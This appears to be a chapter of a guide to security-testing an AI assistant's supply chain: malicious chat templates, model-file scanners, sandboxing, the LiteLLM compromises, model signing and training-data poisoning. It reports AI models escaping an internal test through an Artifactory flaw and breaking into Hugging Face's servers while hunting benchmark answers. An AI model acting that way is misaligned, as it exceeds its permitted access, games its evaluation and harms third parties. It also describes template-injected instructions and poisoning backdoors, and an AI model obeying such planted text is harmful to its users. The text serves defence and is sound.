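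Chat templates carry another kind of instruction. A chat template is a small program written in a language called Jinja. Before each reply, the software that runs a language model uses the template to combine the conversation into one block of text, with markers that show who wrote what. The template can insert sentences that never appear in the chat window, and the model reads them along with everything else. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* considers a GGUF file that is legitimate except for its template. An attacker could use such a template to change how the model behaves without retraining it.

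GGUF files usually store the chat template inside the file, while Safetensors models keep it in a separate one. Either way, the tester should read the copy Larkfield downloaded. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. The tester compares the downloaded template with the one from the model's original developer, then looks for web addresses, commands, and conditions that depend on what the user types. A legitimate template may contain a default instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", but it should not mention a script on an unfamiliar website.

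The tester can also run the template on a few sample conversations and look for sentences in the output that were not in the conversations. The tester should do this on the isolated machine, because a template can also attack the software that processes it. The fake Llama model's template contained such an attack. According to ThreatRoundup, the transformers library blocks it, but servers that use Jinja without its protections do not.

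### Quarantine, hash and identify the file

The tester first downloads the whole repository to the isolated machine without opening the model. The tester then records the files' hashes in the AIBOM, compares them with any the developer has published, and looks through the full list of files, including any that seem unrelated to the model.

A tester should check a repository's name carefully, because a malicious repository can imitate a legitimate one. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It included a script that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about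 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Those numbers were probably inflated to make it look trustworthy, so a tester shouldn't treat popularity as evidence of safety.

Next, the tester identifies each file's true format from its contents. A GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF". A Safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header as readable text. A modern PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive with Pickle instructions inside. File extensions are unreliable evidence of format. Qin and colleagues collected files with extensions that often indicate Pickle, and 1,266 of them had no usable scan result from Hugging Face. They found Pickle in 685 of these files and no Pickle in 580, and could not access the remaining one.

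If a model file's contents don't match its extension, the tester should find out why before scanning it. Even an accidental mismatch can cause a scanner to apply the wrong tests or skip the file. Once the tester knows the format, they can run scanners that support it.

### Scan with more than one tool

A scanner examines a model file without loading it. Most scanners for Pickle files list the functions a file would import and compare them with lists of dangerous or approved functions. In August 2026, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay compared three free scanners in *Beyond F1*. They built 170 test files and grouped them into 145 families, so that renamed copies of one file would count only once. Seventy families were malicious and 65 were benign. The other ten contained damaged files, which they left unlabelled.

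| Scanner | Labelled families with a verdict (of 135) | Malicious families flagged (of 70) | Benign families flagged (of 65) | Median time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 | 14.3 seconds |
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 | 0.96 seconds |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 | 0.06 seconds |

ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached one in only 49.6% of cases. It failed to finish analysing 48 of the 70 malicious families. A company that accepted every file ModelScan didn't flag would have let all 48 through.

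The researchers' title refers to F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms in one number:

*F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed bad items)*

ModelScan made no errors in its 67 verdicts, so its recall for those files was 44 ÷ 44, or 1. If the 48 unfinished malicious families count as missed, recall falls to 44 ÷ (44 + 48), or 0.48. Only the lower score reflects what would happen if Larkfield approved files that had no verdict.

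ModelAudit flagged 130 of the 135 labelled families, including every malicious one. Its F1 score works out to 140 ÷ (140 + 60), or 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.68 that a scanner would score by flagging every file (140 ÷ (140 + 65)).

ModelAudit raised false alarms on benign files because they contained instructions that could run code, although the code was harmless. Lan and colleagues counted these flags as errors because they were measuring whether each file was malicious. If Larkfield's policy were to reject any file that can run code, the same flags would be correct. Before choosing a scanner, a company should decide whether it wants to detect only malicious files or any file that can run code.

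Fickling found no malicious family that the other two had missed. Like ModelAudit, it flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had not finished scanning, so it could serve as a backup for ModelScan. But Fickling flagged every family for which it gave a verdict, including 50 benign ones, so on these test files a user could learn from its warning only that Fickling could analyse that type of file. Using several scanners, as is generally advised, can provide a verdict when one scanner fails, but if the company rejects a file whenever any scanner flags it, adding scanners can never reduce the number of false alarms.

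The eBay files were artificial and all used Pickle or PyTorch formats, so the results don't show how the scanners handle GGUF or Safetensors. ModelScan's coverage also depends heavily on the files it scans. It finished 79.3% of the files in a different benchmark, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026 with their own scanner, DITTO.

DITTO tries to determine what a Pickle file would do with each function. It lets the normal loading software find the Pickle instructions, then intercepts them. It imitates the routine ones and records the sensitive ones without running them. After removing routine steps from this record, it passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else. For example, many image-recognition models use a Python function called `getattr` to find one of their own components. Attackers can use the same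 function, so scanners that check only function names flag all these models. DITTO can identify when a file uses it harmlessly.

The benchmark had 959 benign and 92 malicious files. DITTO reached a verdict on all of them and caught all 92 malicious ones in each of three runs. It raised 20 false alarms across the three runs, an average of 6.7, or 0.7% of the benign files. Its F1 was therefore:

*2 × 92 ÷ (2 × 92 + 6.7 + 0) = 184 ÷ 190.7 = 0.965*

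Qin and colleagues report a score of 0.966. The best existing scanner, ModelScan, scored 0.776, but only on the 833 files it could analyse. The published rates imply that it caught 76 malicious files, missed seven and raised 37 false alarms. Its score falls to 0.74 if the nine malicious files it failed to analyse are counted as missed.

The comparison probably overstates DITTO's advantage over existing scanners, because 706 of the benign files came from a study of those scanners' weaknesses. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had wrongly labelled the other 21 unsafe. Existing scanners would probably do better on a random selection of models. DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model that makes the final judgement. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, but made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In seven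 of the 20 false alarms, the default model's explanation described the file as harmless, but its verdict was still "likely malicious".

DITTO took about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners on the same computer. That difference matters little to a company that checks a few models a month. A public hub with millions of files might use a faster scanner first and run DITTO only on the files that the first scanner flags or can't analyse.

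Attackers can evade scanners, and heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious Pickle models that the platform's own checks did not flag. A sensible rule for Larkfield is to quarantine a file until at least one suitable scanner has finished analysing it and a person has investigated every warning. Python's `pickletools` module helps with the investigation because it prints a file's instructions without running them. If the contractor's adapter imported a function that starts other programs, the tester could ask for a Safetensors version instead of trying to prove that the function was harmless.

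### Load the file in a sandbox

The tester next loads the model on the isolated test machine and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A program needs system calls to open files, connect to a network or start other programs, so malicious code that does any of these things leaves a record, even if the tester doesn't recognise how the attacker hid it.

Checking a file's behavior against a list of expected actions works well for models because loading one is a predictable task. A text editor and a web browser make very different system calls, but two PyTorch models make similar ones. Digregorio and colleagues used this similarity to build a tool called RE-MOAT. They loaded 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded what the models did. After checking each new action by hand, they wrote a list of 4 to 21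 expected actions for each framework and stage of use. RE-MOAT treats any other action as suspicious, such as a network connection while the model loads from a local file.

The tool starts recording just before the load command and stops just after it. This excludes the many files Python opens at startup, which would otherwise hide the few actions of interest. The tool can also record the model while it answers, because some attacks do nothing until then.

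In June 2026, the team reported three tests. The first used 31 working attacks, including four that exploited a Keras weakness nobody had yet made public, and the tool detected them all without attack-specific rules. The second covered 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. The tool flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. This is strong evidence that false alarms are rare. The test doesn't give a true-positive rate, because nobody inspected the other 77,951 files by hand.

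Scanner warnings are far more common. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. That is about 1.3% of models, compared with 0.03% of files in the sandbox test. The samples differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap probably comes from files that could run code but do no harm.

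The third test used the 334 files from earlier research. The tool missed 21 of the 80 files originally labelled malicious. Digregorio and colleagues argue that these 21 were harmless because 18 only printed a message, and the others crashed, needed a missing script, or produced code that nothing would run. After they relabelled these files as benign, the tool made no errors. Their reasoning is sound if the test is for actual damage. But Larkfield would still want to know if a supplier's model contained code that printed a message, because a model has no need for it and the next version might do something worse. A scanner would be more likely than this tool to notice such code.

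A sandbox can only record what happens during the test. The team excluded 10,815 files, about 12% of those it had collected, because they needed software that wasn't installed and might have crashed before doing anything harmful. Larkfield's tester should install everything the model needs and treat a failed load as an unfinished test. Some malware also stops if it detects a sandbox. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model files that did this. According to The Hacker News, the malware from the fake OpenAI repository did check for sandboxes and virtual machines, but a script delivered it rather than the model file.

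RE-MOAT supports PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow. For GGUF files, Larkfield could use the same method with a standard Linux tool such as `strace`. The tester would load several trusted models, note the system calls they shared, and then load the new one. If only the new model tried to read the decoy passwords, the tester would have clear evidence of an attack.

### Convert the file and pin the version

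If Larkfield wants to keep a model that arrived as a Pickle file, it can convert the file to Safetensors. The tester loads the original in the sandbox, copies out the weights and saves them in the new format, without the Pickle instructions. The tester then checks that every tensor has the same values in both files, and that both versions give the same answers to a set of prompts. Larkfield can then use the new file and doesn't need to open the original again.

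Conversion has to happen in the sandbox because it loads the suspicious file. The converter also needs protection. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* describes a weakness HiddenLayer found in Hugging Face's online Safetensors converter, which attackers could have used to hijack the models people submitted. A local converter avoids that risk. For GGUF files, Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar can build a new file with the same weights but without the surplus data or the poisoned template.

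A converted model may still need a script to define its structure. Digregorio and colleagues point out that when a format stores only weights, users have to trust this separate code instead. If possible, Larkfield should use a model structure that its library already includes. Otherwise, someone should read the script, save the approved copy, and prevent the library from downloading a newer one.

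Finally, Larkfield pins the version by configuring its software to request one exact revision of the repository. Otherwise, Hugging Face's libraries normally fetch the newest revision, which may differ from the one the tester approved. Zaban and Shani recommend pinning for this reason. In one of the flaws they found, an attacker could change a repository during the roughly 0.3 seconds between the library's check and its main download. Larkfield would be safest storing the approved files itself and comparing their hashes whenever the assistant starts.

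### Test again when the file or the scanner changes

A series of attacks in November 2026 shows why an approval should apply to only one version of a file. Düzgün, who publishes research as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Fewer people may have been affected, since one person can download a model several times. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models had 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face disabled them.

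Three of the models came from one account and targeted AI agents. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the chat template added a false instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands might obey it.

The other two models came from an account called Mir2k. After the last tensor, each file contained a hidden Windows program that could steal passwords and give an attacker control of the computer. The account uploaded the models with clean chat templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract and start the program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading the files did nothing by itself, and that antivirus programs and Pickle scanners raised no alert.

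If Larkfield had tested one of these models on 25 November, the template and the model's answers would have looked normal, and the sandbox would have recorded nothing unusual. Only a check for surplus data would have exposed the hidden program. Pinning would have kept the malicious template out, but the program would have remained on Larkfield's computers. Without pinning, an automatic update could have installed the template one day after the model passed its tests.

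Larkfield should therefore also repeat the file tests at each update, even if the hash of the weights has not changed. Comparing the new revision with the old one makes this quick. In Mir2k's case, the comparison would have shown a new template that contained a command, and no developer has a good reason to add that to a routine update.

Unchanged files need new scans too, because scanners improve. After researchers disclosed the 2025 Keras flaw, Protect AI added rules to detect it, but other scanners on Hugging Face still missed it weeks later. A file that passed a scan then might fail today, even though its hash is the same. Larkfield can rescan its stored files automatically whenever a scanner gets new rules, and use the AIBOM to find every product that contains a failing file.

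## Testing the software, build pipeline and suppliers

A model file that passes every test in quarantine still needs other people's software before anyone can use it. The programs that merge, convert and serve Larkfield's model depend on other packages, as does the bug-tracker connector. An automated build pipeline downloads the pieces, assembles them and copies the result to the server, and it stores the passwords and keys needed to do this.

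The tester checks every dependency, reviews who can change the build, looks for exposed secrets, and confirms that names and accounts still belong to the expected owners. Finally, the tester tries to replace an approved file in a staging system, which duplicates the real one but serves no customers. Attackers compromised the popular AI package LiteLLM twice in 2026, and the tests that could have stopped the first attack differ from those that could have stopped the second.

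### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is free software that lets an application use more than 100 language models through one interface. Developers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry of Python packages. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM is normally downloaded about 3.4 million times a day.

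The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to look for known flaws. According to the security company Trend Micro, an attacker exploited a badly configured job in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and stole an access token, which is a password for programs. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials, but not all at once, so the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub tool to malicious code. Projects that requested one of those versions then received a program that stole credentials.

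*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's pipeline installed the latest Trivy without pinning a version or checking a hash. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes the exact machine and session involved as unconfirmed.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other computers, and secrets in the system's settings. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that started the malware whenever Python started, even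 if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

Estimates of the damage vary. LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk gives about three hours. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from Shi's AI Notebook, reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The normal rate would have produced about 109,000 in that time, so many projects had probably pinned an older version. The download count also doesn't equal the number of victims, because mirror sites automatically download every package, as a commenter pointed out in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?*. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* cites the security company CloudSEK's estimate that the attack exposed 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK reconstructed that figure and does not present it as a count of breaches.

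LiteLLM was one of many targets. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's account of the wider campaign, describes attacks by TeamPCP from February to May on PyPI, the JavaScript registry npm, and Docker Hub, which distributes ready-made software images. In several investigations, Google's staff saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into the rest of a company's network. The group sold the stolen data or worked with ransomware and extortion gangs. A package that Larkfield installed only to try out a model could therefore have exposed its customer accounts.

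| When | Who could have tested | Test | What the test would have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 19 March | LiteLLM | Review the build pipeline | The pipeline ran the newest Trivy without checking it |
| Before 24 March | A company using LiteLLM | Check dependencies | Its software would accept a new LiteLLM version immediately |
| 24 March, before installation | The same company | Compare the package with its source code | The new versions had no matching release on GitHub |
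| 24 March, during installation | The same company | Install on an isolated machine with decoy passwords | The package contacted an unfamiliar address |
| After the first public warnings | The same company | Scan for known bad versions | The company had installed a malicious version |

The pipeline review could have prevented the whole incident, but only LiteLLM could have done it. For a company using the package, checking dependencies would have been the easiest protection. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it pinned its dependencies. After the final scan, a company would have known to replace its passwords, but the attackers would already have had them.

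### Resolve and check every dependency

A program's list of requirements usually names only the packages its developer chose. Those packages have their own requirements, and the package manager works out the full set during installation, which is called resolving the dependencies. LiteLLM warned that some victims might never have chosen its package, because AI agent frameworks and connectors can install it automatically. Larkfield's bug-tracker connector might do this too.

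The tester installs each program on a clean, isolated machine and adds everything that gets installed to the AIBOM, noting which package required it. A complete list also makes it quicker to check whether a compromised package affects the software. On 11 May 2026, researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM could tell its users that they were safe because its software doesn't install Mistral's package.

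The tester then checks whether the installation is repeatable. A requirement such as "LiteLLM 1.80 or later" can install a different version tomorrow. A lock file fixes the exact version of every package, and it should fix the hashes too, because one version can consist of several files and a publisher can add more later. Since July 2026, PyPI has limited the risk from added files by rejecting new ones for any release more than 14 days old. This wouldn't have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers published new versions instead of changing old ones, although Vanderlee and Carrera present it as protection against attacks of that kind.

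The tester next checks the packages themselves. For the SCA part of the work, a tool such as Google's OSV-Scanner compares their versions with a database of known flaws. For the most important packages, the tester should also compare the published file with the source code on GitHub. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, recommends watching for mismatches between the two. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked 40 of its earlier releases this way and found them all clean. The comparison is easy for readable Python code but harder for compiled programs, which the tester may have to rebuild from source.

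Waiting before installing new package releases protects against malicious ones that nobody has recognised yet. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend refusing packages less than 24 hours old, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, now waits three days by default. Either delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages. Some outdated package managers ignore this setting without warning, so the tester should publish a harmless new package to a private test registry and check whether the build accepts it immediately.

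Waiting also delays security fixes, which has become riskier. LiteLLM now plans to distribute fixes for its worst flaws privately before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to study a public fix and quickly work out how to exploit the original flaw. Larkfield's waiting period should have an exception for urgent fixes, with a person checking each one first.

### Review who can change the build

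The tester maps the steps from source code to the running assistant and records who can edit each step, what outside code it runs and which secrets it can read. Google recommends keeping a separate inventory, called an action bill of materials, of the outside tools in a pipeline. The inventory should include security scanners, since they often have access to the same secrets as the software they check.

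The tester should also report any outside tool that the pipeline requests by version label rather than by commit hash. Someone with enough access can move a version label on GitHub to different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's labels. A commit hash is calculated from a particular state of the code, so it can't point to anything else.

Another common weakness is a GitHub trigger called `pull_request_target`, which can start a job for a stranger's proposed change with access to the project's secrets. Attackers used it against Trivy and in several other campaigns. In the staging copy, the tester can add a decoy secret, propose a harmless change from an account with no special rights, and see whether the job can read the decoy. BoostSecurity searched LiteLLM's pipeline for this weakness and found nothing that would have let an attacker steal credentials, so a review that looked only for this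 problem would have missed the unpinned scanner.

The tester should also try to get round the approval rules. In October 2026, attackers who had taken over the accounts of a LiteLLM owner and two engineers published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how the attackers first tried to change the release program so that it would fetch the package from their own repository. The approval rules blocked this change, so the attackers used the owner's account to turn the rules off.

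The attackers should still have faced one obstacle, because a release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release. The attackers used one stolen account to request the release and the other to approve it. A test two weeks earlier would have found the stricter rule in place. Jensen and Wang believe the owner's account could have removed that rule anyway. The tester at Larkfield should therefore find out whether any single account can change the approval rules and whether anyone receives an alert when the rules change.

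### Look for exposed secrets

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file containing a master key to a public repository. The company quickly removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days later, attackers used the key to enter an experimental platform for AI agents, which stored a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole organisation.

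After the March attack, LiteLLM had built a new release pipeline with isolated environments. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) had also set out plans for short-lived credentials. The experimental platform was outside the main pipeline but held a token that could control that pipeline. Larkfield's tester should therefore start from the credentials and check what each one can access. A search limited to the official build servers might miss a forgotten trial project.

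Secrets can turn up in old versions of files, build logs, software images and the notebooks where data scientists try out code. Application logs also need searching. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that some safety filters could cause users' keys to appear in its logs.

When the tester finds a key, the next step is to check whether it still works. Larkfield can authorise this for its own keys, but a supplier's key should go straight to the supplier, untested. Deleting a key from a repository isn't enough, because someone may already have copied it. After Larkfield cancels a key, the tester should try it again to make sure it fails. This retest would have exposed LiteLLM's mistake in May. In March, Aqua needed a broader retest to confirm that every old credential had stopped working and that no intruder could still read the new ones.

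Some exposed secrets are not in any file. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The tester has to try the default key on the staging server to find this problem.

### Check that names and accounts have not changed hands

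A package or model can keep its name after someone else takes control of it. Many registries let a publisher reset a password by email. If the publisher's address uses an expired domain, an attacker can buy the domain, receive the reset message and publish a new version. Google recommends checking the registration of every maintainer's email domain across the dependency list. The tester should report an expired domain to the registry and the maintainer, but should not buy it or request a password reset, since Larkfield can't authorise an attack on somebody else's account.

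Model repositories need the same check. If a developer renames or deletes an account on a hub, another person may be able to register the old name, and a script that still uses it could download that person's model. The tester compares each account's current owner, creation date and history with the AIBOM.

Outsiders can also exploit the names of Larkfield's private packages. If its engineers have an internal package called "larkfield-tools" and an outsider registers that name on PyPI, a badly configured package manager may install the public package instead. The tester can request the package from a clean machine and see which registry supplies it. Larkfield can also register the name on PyPI itself, using a harmless placeholder.

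AI coding agents can also choose the wrong package. Vanderlee and Carrera describe one that helped add a malicious package, reportedly uploaded by North Korean attackers, to a legitimate cryptocurrency project. Larkfield should review new dependencies the same way whether an engineer or an agent proposes them.

Ownership checks would not have prevented the March 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. North Korean attackers tricked its maintainer and took over the account, so the registered owner was still correct. The registry removed the malicious versions within three hours, so a 24-hour waiting period for new versions would have blocked them.

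### Hubs and external tools are suppliers too

Larkfield doesn't pay Hugging Face for the base model, but it relies on the hub to deliver the right files. In July 2026, an intruder broke into the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in its data-processing software and run code on one of its servers. The intruder then stole credentials and reached several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its own published software was clean.

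The intruder was a group of AI agents. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that they were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test and were looking for the answers to a benchmark. A criminal with similar access might have tried to replace a popular model. If a hub supplies both a file and its hash, an intruder may be able to change both. Larkfield can guard against this by keeping its own copy of the first hash and checking a signature made with a key that the hub doesn't hold.

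The same incident involved another supplier's software, Artifactory, which stores copies of packages from public registries. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install packages only through Artifactory. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in it. Google recommends private package stores like this, and they remain useful, but they belong in the inventory and need updates and tests like any other software.

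Larkfield's connector is also a supplier's product, and it can inherit flaws from libraries that neither Larkfield nor the connector's developer wrote. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to reach tools and data. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that an MCP library from Anthropic would run any command it received. LiteLLM says that it has fixed the flaw in its product and that an attacker would have needed a valid key to exploit it.

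The tester runs the connector against the dummy bug tracker, records which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts, and checks that the connector's account can't open projects the assistant doesn't need. The model reads each tool's text description, so the tester should compare the descriptions at every update and look for new instructions. If the connector runs on the supplier's server, tight permissions matter more because Larkfield has no file to hash or pin, and the supplier can change the program at any time.

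### How model signing works

Signing lets a user check that a model has not changed since a particular person or system approved it. The procedure has six steps:

1. The signer calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the tokenizer, configuration and chat template.
2. The signer lists the file names and hashes in a small file called a manifest.
3. The signer uses a private key to create a digital signature for the manifest.
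4. The user's software, the verifier, calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the model and compares them with the manifest.
5. The verifier uses the signer's public key to confirm that the signature matches the manifest.
6. The verifier confirms that this signer and this version are the ones the company approved.

Signing only the weights would leave an attacker free to change the chat template. The verifier must also reject files not listed in the manifest, or an attacker could add a malicious script alongside the signed files.

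People often neglect the sixth step. Anyone can create a key and make a valid signature with it, so Larkfield needs a reliable way to know which key belongs to the developer. LiteLLM recommends using an exact commit hash to get the public key for its Docker images, because a version label is safe only if nobody can move it to a different commit.

Attackers can also steal a stored private key. In November 2026, LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, in which the signer logs in to prove its identity and receives a certificate that lasts only a few minutes. The certificate ties the signature to a person's account or a build job, and a public log records it. The verifier checks for the expected identity instead of a known key.

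| Situation | Result of a correct check |
|---|---|
| Someone changes a file after signing | Fails |
| An attacker signs a malicious model with a new key | Fails, but only if the verifier checks who signed |
| An attacker substitutes an old signed version with a known flaw | Passes, unless the verifier also checks the version |
| An attacker takes over the official build and signing process | Passes |
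| The supplier trained the model on poisoned data | Passes |

The fourth situation happened to LiteLLM in October, when its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. Keyless signing would probably have made no difference, because the signing request came from the approved build process. But the attackers uploaded the March packages without using that process, so a rule accepting only packages signed by that process could have blocked them. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images only after the March attack.

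The last row applies directly to Larkfield's adapter, because the contractor could sign a backdoor without knowing it was there.

### Try to replace an approved file

A company can record hashes and signatures for every artifact and still have no program that checks them. To test for this, the tester replaces an approved file in the staging copy with a harmless, marked one.

At Larkfield, the tester first confirms that the approved GGUF file loads normally. The tester then makes a copy and adds a short note to its header, such as "Larkfield test 7". The weights are identical, so the assistant will behave the same way, but the file's hash is different. Using an ordinary engineer's account, the tester tries to save this copy in the model store under the approved name, then restarts the assistant.

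The best result is that the store refuses the file. If the store accepts it but the server won't load it, the hash check works and only the store's permissions need attention. If the server loads the file and someone is alerted, the system has monitoring but nothing that blocks the file. If the server loads it and nobody notices, the hash in the AIBOM is only a record, and a real attacker could have used the same route to install a malicious model.

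The tester repeats the exercise with the build system's account and tries to replace both the file and its recorded hash. If one account can change both, the check will catch accidents and careless intruders, but not someone who has stolen that account. The tester then tries an older version of the model with a valid signature. If the server accepts it, the server is checking who signed the file but not whether Larkfield still approves it. The tester can also put marked copies of the adapter, a software package and the connector through the same process, since each may follow a different route to the server.

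The time taken to respond is also worth recording. In October, LiteLLM's staff noticed the malicious release after a little over an hour. PyPI's copies were blocked about 25 minutes later, but the Docker images stayed up for almost another hour because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Larkfield's exercise should therefore continue until someone has removed the marked file and restored the approved one.

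### AI agents as penetration testers

AI agents suit much of this work because it involves reading large amounts of code and repeating similar checks. They have already found serious flaws in the software around models. Wiz's researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM's source code for places where a user's input could run as a program, and the search helped them find two important flaws. One let an outsider open a session with a made-up access token, and Wiz confirmed that it affected hundreds of servers on the internet. The other let a logged-in user take full control of the server.

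OpenAI's models found the Artifactory flaw while trying to escape their test, and found others during the company's later review. Artifactory's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026). The intrusion showed that advanced models can find and exploit new weaknesses in real systems without seeing the source code.

Discoveries like these don't give a true-positive rate. The university network experiment with ARTEMIS offers a better comparison with people, although it did not test a model's supply chain. In it, agents made more false reports than people did, and about two of ARTEMIS's eleven reports were wrong.

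False reports raise the cost of testing because someone has to check them. Suppose Larkfield runs an agent for ten hours at ARTEMIS's lower price of $18 an hour and receives eleven reports. The agent costs $180. If a professional who charges $60 an hour needs an hour to check each report, the checking costs $660. The total of $840 may still be good value, but most of it pays for human work, so a cheaper agent that produces more false reports could cost more overall.

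Agents also need stricter containment than ordinary scanners do. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, yet its models escaped and attacked another company. Larkfield's tester should give an agent only temporary credentials, watch what it does, and block its access to outside systems in more than one way rather than rely on a single package proxy.

Model providers' safeguards can block legitimate security work. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers instead. A tester who plans to use an agent should confirm beforehand that it will carry out the authorised work.

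For many of these tests, a simple script can check the agent's conclusion. It can try the cancelled key, compare a package's hash with the lock file, or read the header of the model the server loaded.

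## Testing training data for poisoning

A build pipeline can pass every security test and still train a model on poisoned data. Suppose Larkfield's contract gives its tester access to the 50,000 examples used to train the adapter, each pairing a programming request with an answer. A few hundred of them might teach the assistant to leave out a security check whenever a request mentions a certain bank. The tester tries to find these examples and tests whether the existing data checks would have caught them.

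This work covers only the adapter's data. For the base model, Larkfield has only the finished weights to examine.

### How poisoned data gets in

Some of the contractor's examples come from public websites. As with LAION-400M's linked images, the content can change after someone has listed it, and a stranger can buy a listed web address after it expires.

An attacker may not even need to own a site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comment sections as a route. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text for language models, and found comment systems on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they put test comments into saved copies of pages and ran these through the extraction and filtering steps that AI developers use. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments,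 and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters:

*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%*

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, roughly 6,500 of them with comment sections, to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Automated software could do that. The estimate assumes that the attacker can post wherever there is a comment system, so moderators and spam filters would make the attack harder. Poisoning through advertisements failed because the advertisements' text didn't appear in the extracted pages.

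Poisoned data can also come through people and companies that a developer trusts. A supplier may sell a dataset that is already poisoned. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that the people who clean and label data can introduce errors by accident or on purpose, and that anyone who can write to the storage can overwrite records. It also notes that some artists and writers poison their own work to deter AI companies from training on it.

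Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback if the company trains on that feedback. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of fake accounts posting positive reviews to make a system recommend certain products more often. If Larkfield later trained its assistant on highly rated answers, attackers could use fake accounts to upvote insecure code.

### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which implied that an attacker would need far more of it for a larger model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through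 each model's data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this harmless effect partly because it is easy to measure without further training.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (units of text), or 0.00016%. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

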